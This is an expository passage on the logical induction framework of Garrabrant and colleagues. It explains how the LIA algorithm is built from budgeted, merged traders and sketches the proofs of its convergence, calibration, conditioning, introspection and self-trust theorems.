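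Garrabrant and colleagues check that the reduced order is still a legitimate trading strategy. The earlier prices are fixed, so the money left is a known positive rational number. Today's loss is a formula in today's prices, and the rest of the calculation needs only maximums and the safe reciprocal, which traders may use. There are infinitely many plausible worlds, but only the truth values of the sentences traded so far matter, and a program can check which combinations agree with D_n. This check is the only point at which LIA itself uses D or the truth tables, since MarketMaker does not use either.

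The budgeted trader can never be more than b dollars down in a plausible world. Budgeter doesn't affect a trader that would never have lost that much. For example, the trader that buys a share of "1+1=2" at 50 cents every day reaches its largest possible loss, $49.50, on day 99, just before D lists the sentence. With a budget of $49, Budgeter stops the trader after day 98, just before it would have started to make money, but with a budget of $50 the trader continues and exploits the market.

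By definition, every trader that exploits the market has some limit on its losses, so a large enough budget never changes its trades. But that limit generally can't be determined from the trader's program, and it also depends on future prices. TradingFirm therefore includes a copy of every trader at every whole-dollar budget.

### Merging all efficient traders

To merge the efficient traders, TradingFirm needs a list of them. LIA cannot make this list by testing every program, because no program can decide in general whether another runs in polynomial time. Garrabrant and colleagues instead use the standard method of listing all pairs of a program and a polynomial f. Each pair defines a trader. On day n, the program runs for at most f(n) steps. If it has produced a valid trading strategy by then, the trader uses that strategy, and otherwise the trader does nothing.

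Every trader on this list is efficient because of the time limit. Every efficient trader is on the list, because its program appears together with a polynomial that gives it enough time. (It actually appears infinitely often, which does no harm.)

The proof uses the polynomial time limit only to make this list, so the same construction works for any class of traders that a program can list. It does not work for the class of all computable traders, because a program with no time limit may run forever without producing an order, and no program can list exactly those that always finish.

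TradingFirm's order for day n is the weighted sum

Σ_k Σ_b 2^(−k−b) · Budgeter(b, trader k),

where k runs through the list of traders and b through the budgets 1, 2, 3 and so on. The third trader with a budget of $4, for instance, has weight 2^−7, or 1/128. Trader k joins on day k and makes no trades before then.

The sum has infinitely many terms, but a program can still write it in finite form. On day n only the first n traders have joined. For each trader, the program works through the trader's formulas piece by piece to calculate a limit C_n on how much the trader could have lost by then at any prices. For example, in the formula 10·(0.5 − p), p is between 0 and 1, so the part in brackets is at most 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 in size and the whole is at most 15. The true maximum is 5, but a crude limit is good enough. Budgets above C_n cannot affect the trader, so all the copies with those budgets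 place the same order, and the program replaces them with one copy that has their total weight, 2^(−k−C_n).

Now suppose that trader k exploits the market. Joining late changes its net worth by at most a fixed amount, so it still exploits the market after missing its first k − 1 days. Some budget b is large enough to leave it alone, and TradingFirm includes that copy with weight 2^(−k−b). All the other copies can lose at most their budgets. The sum of all the budgets, multiplied by their weights, is

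Σ_k Σ_b 2^(−k−b) · b = 2.

In every plausible world, TradingFirm's net worth is therefore at least 2^(−k−b) times trader k's net worth, minus $2. Because that multiplier is fixed, TradingFirm's gains are unlimited whenever trader k's are, and TradingFirm never loses more than $2 in a plausible world. So if any efficient trader exploits the market, TradingFirm does too.

### LIA and the end of the proof

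LIA puts the pieces together with one formula for each day:

LIA_n = MarketMaker_n(TradingFirm_n(LIA_1, …, LIA_{n−1}), LIA_1, …, LIA_{n−1}).

On day n, TradingFirm runs the first n traders, applies their budgets using the prices up to day n − 1, and adds up the results. This produces a formula in which the day-n prices are unknowns. MarketMaker then searches for values of those prices at which the formula gains at most 2^−n dollars in any world, and LIA uses these values as its prices for the day. The construction is not circular because TradingFirm needs only earlier prices to write the formula.

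A small version with traders A and B shows how the prices change. Each trader has a single budget of $1, D lists each day's sentence as a theorem the next day, and MarketMaker's small tolerance is ignored. For ten days the price is 50 cents and B loses 10 cents a day. This uses up B's budget, so Budgeter stops it. With A alone, the price would be 60 cents. A does not trade at that price, so its total gain would stay at 50 cents and it would no longer exploit the market.

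Suppose trader C joins on day 11 with weight 1/8 and always buys one share. The combined order is (1/2)·(0.6 − p) + 1/8, which is zero at 85 cents. At that price A sells a quarter of a share and loses 3.75 cents each day. Its $1 budget and 50 cents of winnings cover these losses for 40 days. From day 51 only C is left, and the price of each new theorem is $1.

The proof that LIA is a logical inductor is by contradiction. Suppose that an efficient trader exploited LIA. TradingFirm would then exploit it too, so TradingFirm's plausible net worth would have no upper limit. But MarketMaker sets prices each day to keep TradingFirm's total gain to at most $1 in every world, so no efficient trader can exploit LIA.

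The same inequality limits what each trader can earn. TradingFirm's net worth is at most $1 and at least 2^(−k−b) times that of trader k with budget b, minus $2, so trader k with that budget can never be more than 3·2^(k+b) dollars ahead. For the third trader on the list with a budget of $10, the limit is $24,576. An interesting trader might be the millionth on the list or much later, and its limit, though finite, is too large to usefully constrain the prices on any particular day.

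The order of the list therefore has a large effect on LIA's early prices. Garrabrant and colleagues do not specify this order or the order in which MarketMaker tries out prices. Different choices give algorithms with different prices and running times, and the proof covers all of them.

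## What was proved about timely learning and calibration

The limit on each trader's winnings is too loose to determine the prices on any particular day, so the theorems about what logical inductors learn concern the long run. Garrabrant and colleagues derive these theorems from the criterion alone, so they hold for LIA and every other logical inductor over a consistent theory Γ.

Nearly all the proofs describe an efficient trader that would exploit any market lacking the property being proved. The sketches below use abrupt rules such as "buy when the price is under 40 cents", which the full proofs replace with continuous ones.

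### Prices in the limit

The convergence theorem states that for every sentence φ, the limit

P_∞(φ) = lim P_n(φ) as n → ∞

exists. Suppose instead that the price of φ kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60 cents. A trader could buy one share at each low and sell it at the next high, making at least 20 cents a time. It holds no shares after a sale, so its profit doesn't depend on whether φ is true.

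The trader has to limit its stake. If it bought and sold 10 shares, then 100, then 1,000, and so on, it would profit on every batch, but its possible loss while holding a batch would grow without limit, so its trading would not count as exploitation. The trader in the proof therefore always holds between zero and one share.

By the limit coherence theorem, P_∞ is coherent with respect to Γ. This means that P_∞ defines a probability measure on the worlds consistent with Γ, and P_∞(φ) is the probability of the set of worlds where φ is true.

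If the price of a theorem settled below $1, a trader could profit by buying a share every day once D had established the theorem. Likewise, a trader could profit by selling a share of a refutable sentence every day if its price settled above zero. If Γ rules out φ and ψ both being true, the price of "φ or ψ" must also settle at the sum of their prices. Suppose instead that the prices of φ, ψ and "φ or ψ" settle at 30, 40 and 60 cents. Once D has ruled out both being true, a trader can buy "φ or ψ" for 60 cents and sell φ and ψ for 70 cents in total. The payoffs cancel in every plausible world, so the trader makes about 10 cents a day forever.

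These traders depend on when D has ruled something out and when the prices have nearly settled. They don't have to compute this, because the right starting day can be a constant in the program. The criterion covers every efficient program, including the one with the right constant.

For Peano arithmetic, Yuan describes the doubt that remains in the limit as uncertainty about which model of the axioms is the "true" natural numbers. Demski's earlier procedure also has a coherent limit, so the main advance of logical induction is in what happens before the limit.

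### Learning before the proofs arrive

The provability induction theorem covers any efficiently computable sequence φ_1, φ_2, φ_3, … of theorems of Γ. It states that

P_n(φ_n) → 1 as n → ∞.

Similarly, if Γ refutes every sentence in the sequence, P_n(φ_n) → 0. How long the proofs are makes no difference.

Suppose D does not list φ_n until day 2ⁿ, and the market prices each φ_n at 90 cents on day n. A trader buys a share of φ_1 on day 1. The proof arrives on day 2, so the share is worth $1 in every plausible world and the trader is 10 cents ahead. It then buys φ_2 (proved on day 4), followed by φ_4 (day 16) and φ_16 (day 65,536). The trader never holds more than one unproved share, so it is never more than 90 cents down. It gains 10 cents whenever a proof arrives, so its gains have no upper limit and it exploits the market.

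A trader that bought a share every day would fail because its worst-case loss would keep growing. By day 1,000 it would have spent $900, but D would have listed only the first nine theorems, so in the worst plausible world it would be down $891.

The trader also has to detect when a proof has arrived. Comparing a sentence with everything in D_n can take too long for an efficient program, so on day n the trader spends only about n steps on each check. If a check hasn't finished by then, the trader treats the sentence as unproved. It eventually detects every proof, though sometimes late.

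Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of a slow program, prg, that always outputs 0, 1 or 2, although Γ cannot prove this for all inputs. For each n, Γ does prove "prg(n) is 0, 1 or 2", because running the program on n shows its output. The sentences are quick to write down, so the price of the nth sentence on day n approaches 1, however long the program takes to run. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to G. H. Hardy coming to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough of the earlier ones.

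They call this kind of learning timely. A market assigns the values p_n to the sentences φ_n in a timely manner if for every ε > 0 there is a day N such that

|P_n(φ_n) − p_n| < ε for all n > N.

In the reasoner's spreadsheet, these are the prices on the diagonal. Checking the nth sentence on day n is a fairly arbitrary choice. If an efficient program can write down φ_n, another can write down φ_(n²), so the theorem also applies to the sequence φ_1, φ_4, φ_9 and so on. On day 100 the market then prices the 10,000th sentence of the original sequence. The same argument doesn't work for φ_(2ⁿ), because writing that sentence may take exponential time.

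The definition puts no limit on N. In the example with proofs on day 2ⁿ, the trader has made 40 cents by day 65,536 and must wait until day 2^65,536 for its next 10 cents. A market could keep the price at 90 cents for an extremely long time before this trader made a dollar. Timely learning means that the prices eventually stay ahead of the proofs, perhaps by an ever-growing margin, but it guarantees nothing about the first billion sentences.

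Provability induction also requires every sentence in the sequence to be a theorem. The preemptive learning theorem applies to any efficiently computable sequence of sentences, and compares the price of φ_n on day n with its later prices:

lim inf P_n(φ_n) = lim inf (sup_{m≥n} P_m(φ_n)),
lim sup P_n(φ_n) = lim sup (inf_{m≥n} P_m(φ_n)),

where the outer limits are taken as n → ∞. The expression sup_{m≥n} P_m(φ_n) is the highest level that the price of φ_n reaches from day n onwards, and the lim inf is the long-run floor of a sequence. If every φ_n eventually reaches 70 cents, for instance, then its price on day n cannot be 50 cents for infinitely many n. The second equation is the corresponding statement about ceilings. In short, whatever the market is going to learn about these sentences eventually, it learns in a timely manner.

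The obvious trader buys φ_n at 50 cents on day n and sells it later at 70 cents, but it can run up unlimited debt while it waits to sell. Suppose a trader spends $1 a day on purchases it can resell for $2, but can't resell what it bought on day n until day 4n. By day 1,000 it has spent $1,000 and received $500, and its debt keeps growing even though every purchase eventually makes money.

Garrabrant and colleagues solve this with a lemma about return on investment. Suppose an efficient program lists infinitely many traders, and the kth does nothing before day k. Suppose also that an efficient formula calculates from the prices how many shares each one trades, and that each one's eventual profit, in every world consistent with Γ, is at least a fixed fraction ε of that number. Then the number of shares traded by the kth trader must approach zero as k grows. Otherwise a single trader could run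 them all and profit without limit, scaling down new purchases so that its unsettled investments never exceeded one share in total.

The diagonal shows the price of φ_n only on day n, and a market could conceivably get that price right and then forget it. The persistence of knowledge theorem rules this out. If the φ_n are an efficiently computable sequence of sentences, the p_n are an efficiently computable sequence of rational probabilities, and P_∞(φ_n) − p_n → 0, then

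sup_{m≥n} |P_m(φ_n) − p_n| → 0.

For large n, the price of φ_n therefore stays close to p_n on day n and on every later day. If it didn't, a series of traders could profit. The kth trader would look through φ_1 to φ_k on day k, buy any priced clearly below their eventual level, and sell them once the prices had risen.

Logical inductors also learn relationships between sentences whose truth they cannot yet predict. Suppose that for each n, exactly one of "prg(n) = 0", "prg(n) = 1" and "prg(n) = 2" is true, though which one may vary with n. The sum of their prices on day n approaches 1. If the sum kept reaching $1.10, a trader could sell one share of each, eventually pay out exactly $1, and keep 10 cents. Garrabrant and colleagues extend this to linear inequalities in general, as long as an efficient program can write them down and their coefficients stay bounded. For example, if exactly three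 sentences in every group of seven are true, the seven prices eventually add up to about 3, even while they don't show which three are true.

In the comments on Yuan's article, Benson-Tilsen argued that logical inductors can also learn from analogies. If an efficient program can pair hard sentences from two fields so that both sentences in a pair usually have the same truth value, their prices should come to match, except where the market can predict a difference. The mathematician Mike Shulman doubted that many of the analogies mathematicians use could be written as matching lists of sentences.

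### Patterns that look random

Let φ_n be the sentence "the Ack(n,n)th digit of π is a 7". The Ackermann function, Ack, grows so fast that nobody could write out Ack(4,4) in decimal. The sentences are easy to write down. Some are presumably true and others false, but there is no known quick way to tell which. Preemptive learning would give φ_n a price near 10 cents on day n if each sentence's price were later at 10 cents for some time, but it doesn't prove that the prices ever reach 10 cents.

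To fill the gap, Garrabrant and colleagues define what it means for a sequence to look random to a reasoner with limited time. A weighting gives each day n a number w_n between 0 and 1. It might give 1 to the days someone wants to examine and 0 to the rest. The weighting is divergent if its numbers add up to infinity, so that it never runs out of days. It is generable from the market if an efficient program can write each w_n as one of the continuous formulas that traders use. Let Thm(φ) be 1 if Γ proves φ and 0 otherwise. A sequence of decidable sentences is pseudorandom with frequency p if

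(Σ_{i≤n} w_i·Thm(φ_i)) / (Σ_{i≤n} w_i) → p

for every divergent weighting generable from the market. In other words, no efficient rule can pick out a subsequence that is true more or less often than the rest.

The theorem on learning pseudorandom frequencies states that if an efficiently computable sequence of decidable sentences φ_n is pseudorandom with frequency p in this sense, then P_n(φ_n) → p.

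Suppose p is 10% but the price keeps falling to 6 cents. A trader buys at those times and never holds more than one unsettled share. The amounts it buys are a divergent weighting generable from the market, so by the definition of pseudorandomness a tenth of its shares pay out in the long run. It gains about 4 cents a share on average, so it exploits the market. When p = 1, this is the trader from provability induction.

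If the digits of π are pseudorandom, which the theorem does not show, the price of "the Ack(n,n)th digit of π is a 7" on day n approaches 10%. If some efficient rule can predict these digits better than that, a trader can use the rule, and prices have to reflect it. In both cases, the price of each sentence moves to 0 or 1 after D settles it.

### Calibration and bias

A market can find real patterns and still see others that aren't there. The calibration theorems limit the second kind of mistake.

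The most useful of them is recurring unbiasedness. For any efficiently computable sequence of decidable sentences and any divergent weighting generable from the market, let

Bias_n = (Σ_{i≤n} w_i·(P_i(φ_i) − Thm(φ_i))) / (Σ_{i≤n} w_i).

Bias_n is the average price minus the share of sentences that are true, both weighted by w. By the theorem, 0 is a limit point of Bias_n, so the bias comes arbitrarily close to 0 infinitely often. If the bias converges, it converges to 0.

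Recurring calibration follows by choosing weights that pick out a range of prices. Let a and b be rational numbers, and let w_i be a continuous version of the test "a < P_i(φ_i) < b". It is 0 outside the range and 1 well inside it, and it changes gradually near the ends, over a width δ_i > 0 that an efficient program can compute. If these weights add up to infinity, consider the weighted frequency of truth,

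(Σ_{i≤n} w_i·Thm(φ_i)) / (Σ_{i≤n} w_i).

Suppose the market keeps pricing sentences between a and b. If the share of those sentences that are true converges, its limit is between a and b inclusive. If the share doesn't converge, it still has a limit point in that range. For example, if the prices are between 79 and 81 cents and the share converges, its limit is between 79% and 81%.

To prove recurring unbiasedness, suppose that from some day onwards the average price is always more than 10 cents too low. Consider a series of traders in which the kth starts on day k and buys small amounts of each sentence, in proportion to the weights, until it has bought one share in total. The average is too low whenever it finishes, so its eventual profit is at least 5 cents, and the lemma about return on investment rules out such a series. The argument works only if the error persists, because if the average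 error kept changing sign, a trader might finish buying when the average was too high.

Such swings can happen even when the prices are reasonable. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a sequence of sentences in clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. Every sentence in the kth cluster is equivalent to "the Ack(k,k)th digit of π is even", so they are all true or all false. With the usual definition of the Ackermann function, the first three clusters depend on the 3rd, 7th and 61st digits after the decimal point, which are 1, 6 and 5. So the first sentence is false, the next 10 are true and the next 100 are false. The share of true sentences is 91% after the first 11 and 9% after the first 111.

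A reasoner who can't predict the later digits should price every sentence in a new cluster at 50 cents. Each cluster contains more than 90% of all the sentences so far, so more than 90% of the sentences have been true after a true cluster, and fewer than 10% after a false one. If true and false clusters both keep turning up, the frequency of truth never settles, and the reasoner looks badly calibrated except on the rare days when the frequency passes through 50%. The most we can ask for in this case is that 50% be a limit point of the frequency.

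A stronger version of the theorem on pseudorandom frequencies shows that logical inductors settle on 50 cents for these sentences if the digits are hard to predict. In this version, the frequency of truth is tested only with patient weightings, which put a bounded total weight on the days from n to f(n), where f can be chosen to grow very fast. With a suitable f, a patient weighting cannot put nearly all its weight on one huge cluster before a program has time to work out the answer.

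The bias converges to 0 if an efficient program can compute the answer to each prediction by the time the next prediction is due. Let f be a strictly increasing function with f(n) > n, which a program can compute in time polynomial in f(n). Suppose that the weights are zero except on days f(1), f(2), f(3), …, and that a program can compute Thm(φ_{f(n)}) in O(f(n+1)) time. Then Bias_n → 0 by the theorem on unbiasedness from feedback.

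If the prices are too low on average, the trader in this proof buys on day f(i) and sells on day f(i+1), when the market price must be close to the true value because an efficient program can compute that value. The trader risks only a small fraction of its wealth on each prediction, so it can never lose more than its starting dollar, while its gains multiply.

Calibration alone is a weak property, because a reasoner can improve its calibration by making bad predictions. Suppose it has given 80% to 100 sentences, of which only 70 are true. It can then give 80% to 50 more sentences that it knows are true. This makes 120 of the 150 sentences true, which is 80%, but the 50 new probabilities are clearly too low. A reasoner that keeps doing this violates recurring unbiasedness if an efficient rule can pick out the added sentences, because their average probability is 80% and all of them are true.

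### Independent sentences and new assumptions

The calibration results apply only to sentences that Γ eventually proves or refutes. For other sentences, the non-dogmatism theorem shows that P_∞(φ) < 1 if Γ does not prove φ, and P_∞(φ) > 0 if Γ does not refute φ. If the price of an unrefuted sentence approached zero, a trader could exploit the market by buying one more share each time the price halved. For the slow program prg, the price of the nth instance on day n approaches 1 as n grows, but the limiting price of the general statement stays below 1 because Γ cannot prove it.

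Theories with infinitely many axioms need more than non-dogmatism about single sentences, because if the market gave each axiom an independent 50% chance, the probability that they were all true would be zero. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore prove a uniform version. If a program can list the sentences φ_1, φ_2, φ_3, … and they are jointly consistent with Γ, then there is a constant ε > 0 such that P_∞(φ_n) ≥ ε for every n. For example, φ_n might be the conjunction of the first n axioms of ZFC, the standard set theory. A further theorem sets a higher minimum price for simpler sentences. There is a constant C > 0 such that every sentence Γ does not refute has a limiting price of at least C·2^(−κ(φ)), where κ(φ) is roughly the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs φ.

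These results connect logical induction with Solomonoff's method of predicting data. Let M(σ) be the probability that this method gives to data beginning with the finite string of bits σ. The function M is an example of a universal semimeasure. To ask a logical inductor about data, add symbols b_1, b_2, b_3, … that Γ never mentions, one for each bit. The string 01101 then becomes the sentence ¬b_1 ∧ b_2 ∧ b_3 ∧ ¬b_4 ∧ b_5. The theorem on domination of the universal semimeasure states that there is a constant C > 0 such that

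P_∞(σ) ≥ C·M(σ)

for every finite string σ.

If no constant worked, some strings would cost an arbitrarily small fraction of their probability under M. For any k, a trader could spend at most $1 on such strings and receive at least k + 1 dollars on average if M were the right distribution. The trader must receive at least the average on some possible sequence of bits, and Γ can't rule that sequence out because it doesn't mention the symbols. The trader could therefore make at least k dollars while risking at most $1. Combining such traders for ever larger k would exploit the market.

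The reverse does not hold, because for every constant C there is a string σ with P_∞(σ) > C·M(σ). In their 2017 abridgement, Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of the set of sequences that encode completions of Peano arithmetic, to which P_∞ assigns positive probability and M assigns none. This is possible because a program can approximate M with estimates that only rise, whereas a logical inductor's prices can rise and fall as they converge.

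The last theorem concerns adding an assumption ψ to Γ. Define the conditional price as

P_n(φ | ψ) = P_n(φ ∧ ψ) / P_n(ψ)

if the numerator is smaller than the denominator, and as 1 otherwise. The cap is necessary because the market might not yet have learned how "and" works for these sentences. If it priced "φ and ψ" at 12 cents and ψ at 1 cent, the ratio would be 1,200%.

The theorem on closure under conditioning states that the market of conditional prices P_n(· | ψ) is a logical inductor over Γ ∪ {ψ}. If the market instead conditions on day n on the first n sentences of an efficiently computable sequence, it is a logical inductor over Γ together with the whole sequence. The proof assumes that the enlarged theory is consistent.

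The proof turns a trader that exploits the conditional prices into one that exploits the original market. Suppose "φ and ψ" costs 20 cents and ψ costs 50 cents, so the conditional price of φ is 40 cents. When the first trader buys a share of φ at 40 cents, the second buys a share of "φ and ψ" and sells 0.4 shares of ψ, at no net cost. If ψ is false, nothing pays out. If ψ is true, the second trader gains 60 cents when φ is true and loses 40 cents when it is false, as the first trader would. The full proof must also handle the cap and assumptions that change from day to day.

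Conditional prices therefore have all the properties in this section with respect to the enlarged theory. One could start with a logical inductor over an empty theory and obtain one for Peano arithmetic by conditioning on a few more of its axioms each day.

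## What was proved about self-knowledge and self-trust

Most of the theorems so far hold even for theories that cannot describe computer programs. A logical inductor is a program, so if Γ can describe programs, it can also describe the inductor's prices. Traders can then buy and sell shares in sentences such as "Goldbach's conjecture will cost more than 90 cents on day 1,000". Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the prices of such sentences become accurate in a timely manner, and that current prices come to reflect the market's predictions of its later prices.

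### How a theory describes prices

These theorems assume that Γ can represent computable functions. For every computable function f on the positive whole numbers, there must be a formula γ_f(n, v) such that, for all n and y,

y = f(n) if and only if Γ ⊢ ∀v: γ_f(n, v) ↔ v = y.

The symbol ⊢ means "proves", so Γ must prove the right output of every such program and no wrong one. Peano arithmetic can do this if it is consistent. An inconsistent theory cannot, because it proves every output.

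The sentence "f(3) > 4" contains the definition of f rather than its value, so it is quick to write even if f(3) would take centuries to compute. Similarly, an efficient program can write a sentence about the market's price on day 2ⁿ without running the market up to that day.

Prices are numbers, so the market also needs a way to estimate numbers. A logically uncertain variable is a formula X(v) such that Γ proves exactly one value of v satisfies it. "v = 0.5" is a trivial example. A better example is "v is 1 if the twin prime conjecture is true, and 0 otherwise", which has a single value that nobody knows. The price of φ on day n is also a logically uncertain variable. Garrabrant and colleagues consider only variables that Γ proves are between 0 and 1.

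The obvious way to estimate X is to divide the range from 0 to 1 into equal intervals, multiply the lower end of each interval by the price of "X is in this interval", and add up the results. But the market may not yet have learned that X has only one value. If there are four intervals and each of the four sentences costs $1, the estimate is 0 + 1/4 + 1/2 + 3/4 = 1.5, which is outside the range. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore define the expectation of X on day n as

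E_n(X) = Σ_{i=0}^{n−1} (1/n)·P_n("X > i/n").

This copies a formula from ordinary probability, where the mean of a variable V between 0 and 1 is the integral of Pr(V > x) from 0 to 1. The result always lies between 0 and 1 because every price does.

Suppose that on day 4 the sentences "X > 0", "X > 1/4", "X > 1/2" and "X > 3/4" cost 100, 90, 50 and 20 cents. The expectation of X is the average of these prices in dollars, 0.65, which is also the cost of a bundle containing a quarter of a share in each sentence. If X turns out to be 0.6, the first three sentences are true and the bundle pays 75 cents. On day n, the corresponding bundle pays the value of X to within 1/n, so traders can use it to bet on numbers.

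Let x_n ≈ y_n mean that the difference between x_n and y_n approaches zero as n grows. For each variable X, the expectations E_n(X) converge. If Γ proves that Z_n is the average of X_n and Y_n for every n, then E_n(Z_n) ≈ (E_n(X_n) + E_n(Y_n))/2. Let 1(φ) be the variable that is 1 if φ is true and 0 otherwise. Then E_n(1(φ_n)) ≈ P_n(φ_n), where P_n(φ_n) is the price of φ_n. The last two results and the theorems below require efficiently computable sequences.

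### Introspection

Let ψ_n be the sentence "a_n < P_n(φ_n) < b_n", which states that today's price of φ_n is between two bounds. The bounds may depend continuously on the market's prices. The introspection theorem states that for any efficiently computable margins δ_n > 0 that shrink to zero, there are errors ε_n > 0, also shrinking to zero, such that

- if P_n(φ_n) is between a_n + δ_n and b_n − δ_n, then P_n(ψ_n) > 1 − ε_n
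- if P_n(φ_n) is not between a_n − δ_n and b_n + δ_n, then P_n(ψ_n) < ε_n.

Suppose the bounds are 60 and 80 cents and the margin is 1 cent. On a late enough day, ψ_n costs almost $1 if φ_n costs 70 cents, and almost nothing if φ_n costs 85 cents. If φ_n costs 60.5 cents, the theorem does not constrain the price of ψ_n.

A trader can enforce this without running the market's program, because its formula can use today's price of φ_n. If φ_n costs 70 cents and ψ_n is cheap, the trader buys ψ_n. Each share of ψ_n is worth $1 in every plausible world once D has established the price of φ_n on that day. The margin is necessary because the trader's order has to shrink gradually to zero as the price of φ_n nears 60 or 80 cents.

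It follows that P_n(φ_n) ≈ E_n("P_n(φ_n)"), so the difference between the market's current price for φ_n and its estimate of that price goes to zero as n grows. This does not guarantee an accurate estimate for a single sentence on a single day, since the market may not yet have learned how the sentence relates to its own program.

### Sentences about their own price

Introspection might seem to invite paradox. The sentence χ_n, "my price on day n is below 50 cents", has a version for every fraction p between 0 and 1, with

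Γ ⊢ χ_n ↔ (P_n(χ_n) < p).

If p = 0.8, χ_n amounts to "the price of this sentence on day n is below 80 cents". The theorem on paradox resistance is that P_n(χ_n) → p, so here the price approaches 80 cents.

As in the 50-cent version, a continuous trader can profit whenever the price is clearly below or above 80 cents, so both errors must disappear over time.

The price cannot be 80 cents every day either. Every χ_n would then be false, and a trader that always sold one share, waiting for each bet to settle before making the next, would gain 80 cents per share. If the price were always just under 80 cents, every χ_n would be true, and a trader that always bought would gain about 20 cents per share. The price must therefore be below 80 cents on infinitely many days and at or above it on infinitely many others. By recurring unbiasedness, 80% is a limit point of the share of these sentences that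 are true.

Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to a friend with a very precise brain scanner, who asks how likely you think it is that at 10am tomorrow you will give this very claim a probability below 80%. If you grow confident that the claim is true, you have a reason to doubt it, and if you grow confident that it is false, you have a reason to believe it. The stable response is to settle so close to 80% that you can't tell whether the reading will be above or below it, and to think it about 80% likely that the reading will be below. After day n the puzzle disappears, because anyone with enough computing time can calculate whether the price was below 80 cents.

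Paradoxical sentences also show that the average of two logical inductors need not be a logical inductor. Let P be a logical inductor, and let χ_n say that P's price for χ_n on day n is below 80 cents. P's price for χ_n then approaches 80 cents. One can build a second inductor, Q, that also withstands traders who can look up P's prices. On day n these traders can tell whether χ_n is true, so Q's price for it approaches $1 when it is true and zero when it is false. The average of the two prices is then about 90 cents for true sentences and 40 cents for false ones. A trader can exploit the averaged market by buying when the price is near 90 cents and selling when it is near 40.

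The limiting prices of logical inductors have a similar gap. One reply to Sam Eisenstat's comment on *The set of Logical Inductors is not Convex* gives a counting argument. Two different limits have uncountably many weighted averages, but there are only countably many programs, so most of these averages are not the limit of any logical inductor. The reply does not settle the case of computable weights.

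### Expecting later prices

In ordinary probability theory, today's belief is an average of the beliefs one might have tomorrow. A detective who is sure that tomorrow's evidence will show Miss Scarlet to be the murderer should suspect her today. Logical inductors have a similar property, although their prices change through computation as well as new evidence.

To state it, choose a later day f(n) for each day n. Garrabrant and colleagues call f a deferral function if f(n) > n and a program can compute f(n) in time polynomial in f(n). Examples are n + 1 and 2ⁿ. For every deferral function f and efficiently computable sequence of variables X_n between 0 and 1,

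E_n(X_n) ≈ E_n("E_{f(n)}(X_n)").

This is the theorem on expected future expectations. Its version for sentences, called no expected net update, is

P_n(φ_n) ≈ E_n("P_{f(n)}(φ_n)").

Suppose φ_n costs 50 cents today, but the market's expected value for its price on day f(n) is 70 cents. A trader buys one share of φ_n for 50 cents and sells, for 70 cents, the bundle that pays the price of φ_n on day f(n). On that day, the trader sells its share at the current price, whatever that is. It owes the same amount on the bundle, to within 1/n, so it keeps about 20 cents. If such gaps kept appearing, a trader could exploit the market. The second condition on f lets an efficient trader recognise day f(n) when it arrives.

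This is still a weak form of trust. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a reasoner that gives φ a probability of 50% and is sure that it will later compute whether φ is true and then believe the opposite, giving φ probability 0 if φ is true and 1 if φ is false. Its expected later probability is 50%, the same as its current one, yet it clearly has no confidence in its later beliefs.

### Trusting later prices

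A reasoner that trusts itself should satisfy something like

Pr_now(φ | Pr_later(φ) > p) ≥ p.

On the assumption that it will later give φ a probability above p, the reasoner now gives φ a probability of at least p. For example, even if it thinks φ is unlikely today, it should give φ at least 95% on the assumption that it will later give φ more than 95%.

This inequality can fail as written when φ is a sentence about its own later price. Let φ_n be "my price on day f(n) is below 80 cents". As before, its price on day f(n) approaches 80 cents as n grows, and so does its price on day n, by no expected net update. The negation of φ_n, "the price of φ_n on day f(n) is at least 80 cents", therefore has a price of about 20 cents on day n. With this sharp condition, self-trust would require the sentence "φ_n is true and its price on day f(n) is at least 80 cents" to have a price of at least about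 0.8 × 20 = 16 cents on day n. But Γ refutes that sentence, so its price approaches zero.

Today's prices are right about this. Anyone who learns that the later price is at least 80 cents knows more about φ_n than the later price itself reflects. The theorem therefore replaces the sharp condition with a gradual one,

Ind_δ(x > p) = 0 if x ≤ p, (x − p)/δ if p < x ≤ p + δ, and 1 if x > p + δ.

If p is 80 cents and δ is 1 cent, the value of this indicator is 0 at 80 cents, one half at 80.5 cents and 1 from 81 cents upwards. Write I_n for Ind_{δ_n}(P_{f(n)}(φ_n) > p_n), where the δ_n are efficiently computable positive fractions and the thresholds p_n may depend continuously on the market's prices. The self-trust theorem states that

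E_n("1(φ_n)·I_n") ≳ p_n·E_n("I_n"),

where ≳ means that any amount by which the left side falls short of the right side shrinks to zero. Dividing both sides by E_n("I_n") gives the informal reading above.

The paradoxical sentence no longer causes a problem. Its price on day f(n) eventually comes so close to 80 cents that the indicator is almost zero (at 80.001 cents, for example, it is 0.001), so both sides of the inequality are close to zero. A logical inductor assigns φ_n a probability close to zero given that the sentence's later price is exactly 80 cents, but about 80% given only that the later price is extremely close to 80 cents.

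The insane reasoner violates the theorem. With a threshold of 90%, it thinks there is a 50% chance that its later probability for φ will be above the threshold, and that this will happen only if φ is false. The left side of the inequality is therefore 0, and the right side is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45.

A trader can profit from a market that behaves like this. It buys the bundle that pays 1(φ_n)·I_n and sells p_n bundles that each pay I_n, keeping the difference if the purchase costs less than the sale brings in. On day f(n) it sells I_n shares of φ_n. Those shares cancel the first bundle, and it receives more than p_n dollars for each, enough to cover what it owes on the second. If the later price is not above p_n, I_n is zero and the trader owes nothing. The size of the final sale has to depend continuously on that day's price, so this trader could not use a sharp threshold.

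The inequality allows a small error, which matters when the later belief is improbable. Suppose the market assigns only a 1% chance to φ_n costing more than 90 cents on day f(n). The right side is then at most 0.9 cents, so an error of 1 cent is enough for the inequality to hold even if current prices imply that such a high price would certainly be a mistake. The theorem is therefore informative only for later beliefs that keep a reasonable chance of occurring as n grows. It also doesn't give a day by which the error must be small, or show whether this kind of trust would lead an agent to keep its own design.

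### Consistency and halting

Self-trust concerns the market's prices, but one can also ask whether a logical inductor trusts the theory Γ from which it learns. Let Con(Γ)(k) be the sentence "no proof of a contradiction from Γ has k or fewer symbols". If Γ is consistent, then for every computable function f,

P_n(Con(Γ)(f(n))) → 1.

The function can grow as fast as the Ackermann function. Each of these sentences is a theorem, because one could in principle check in Γ all the proofs up to the given length and find no contradiction. The sentences are quick to write, so provability induction applies to them long before anyone could carry out the check.

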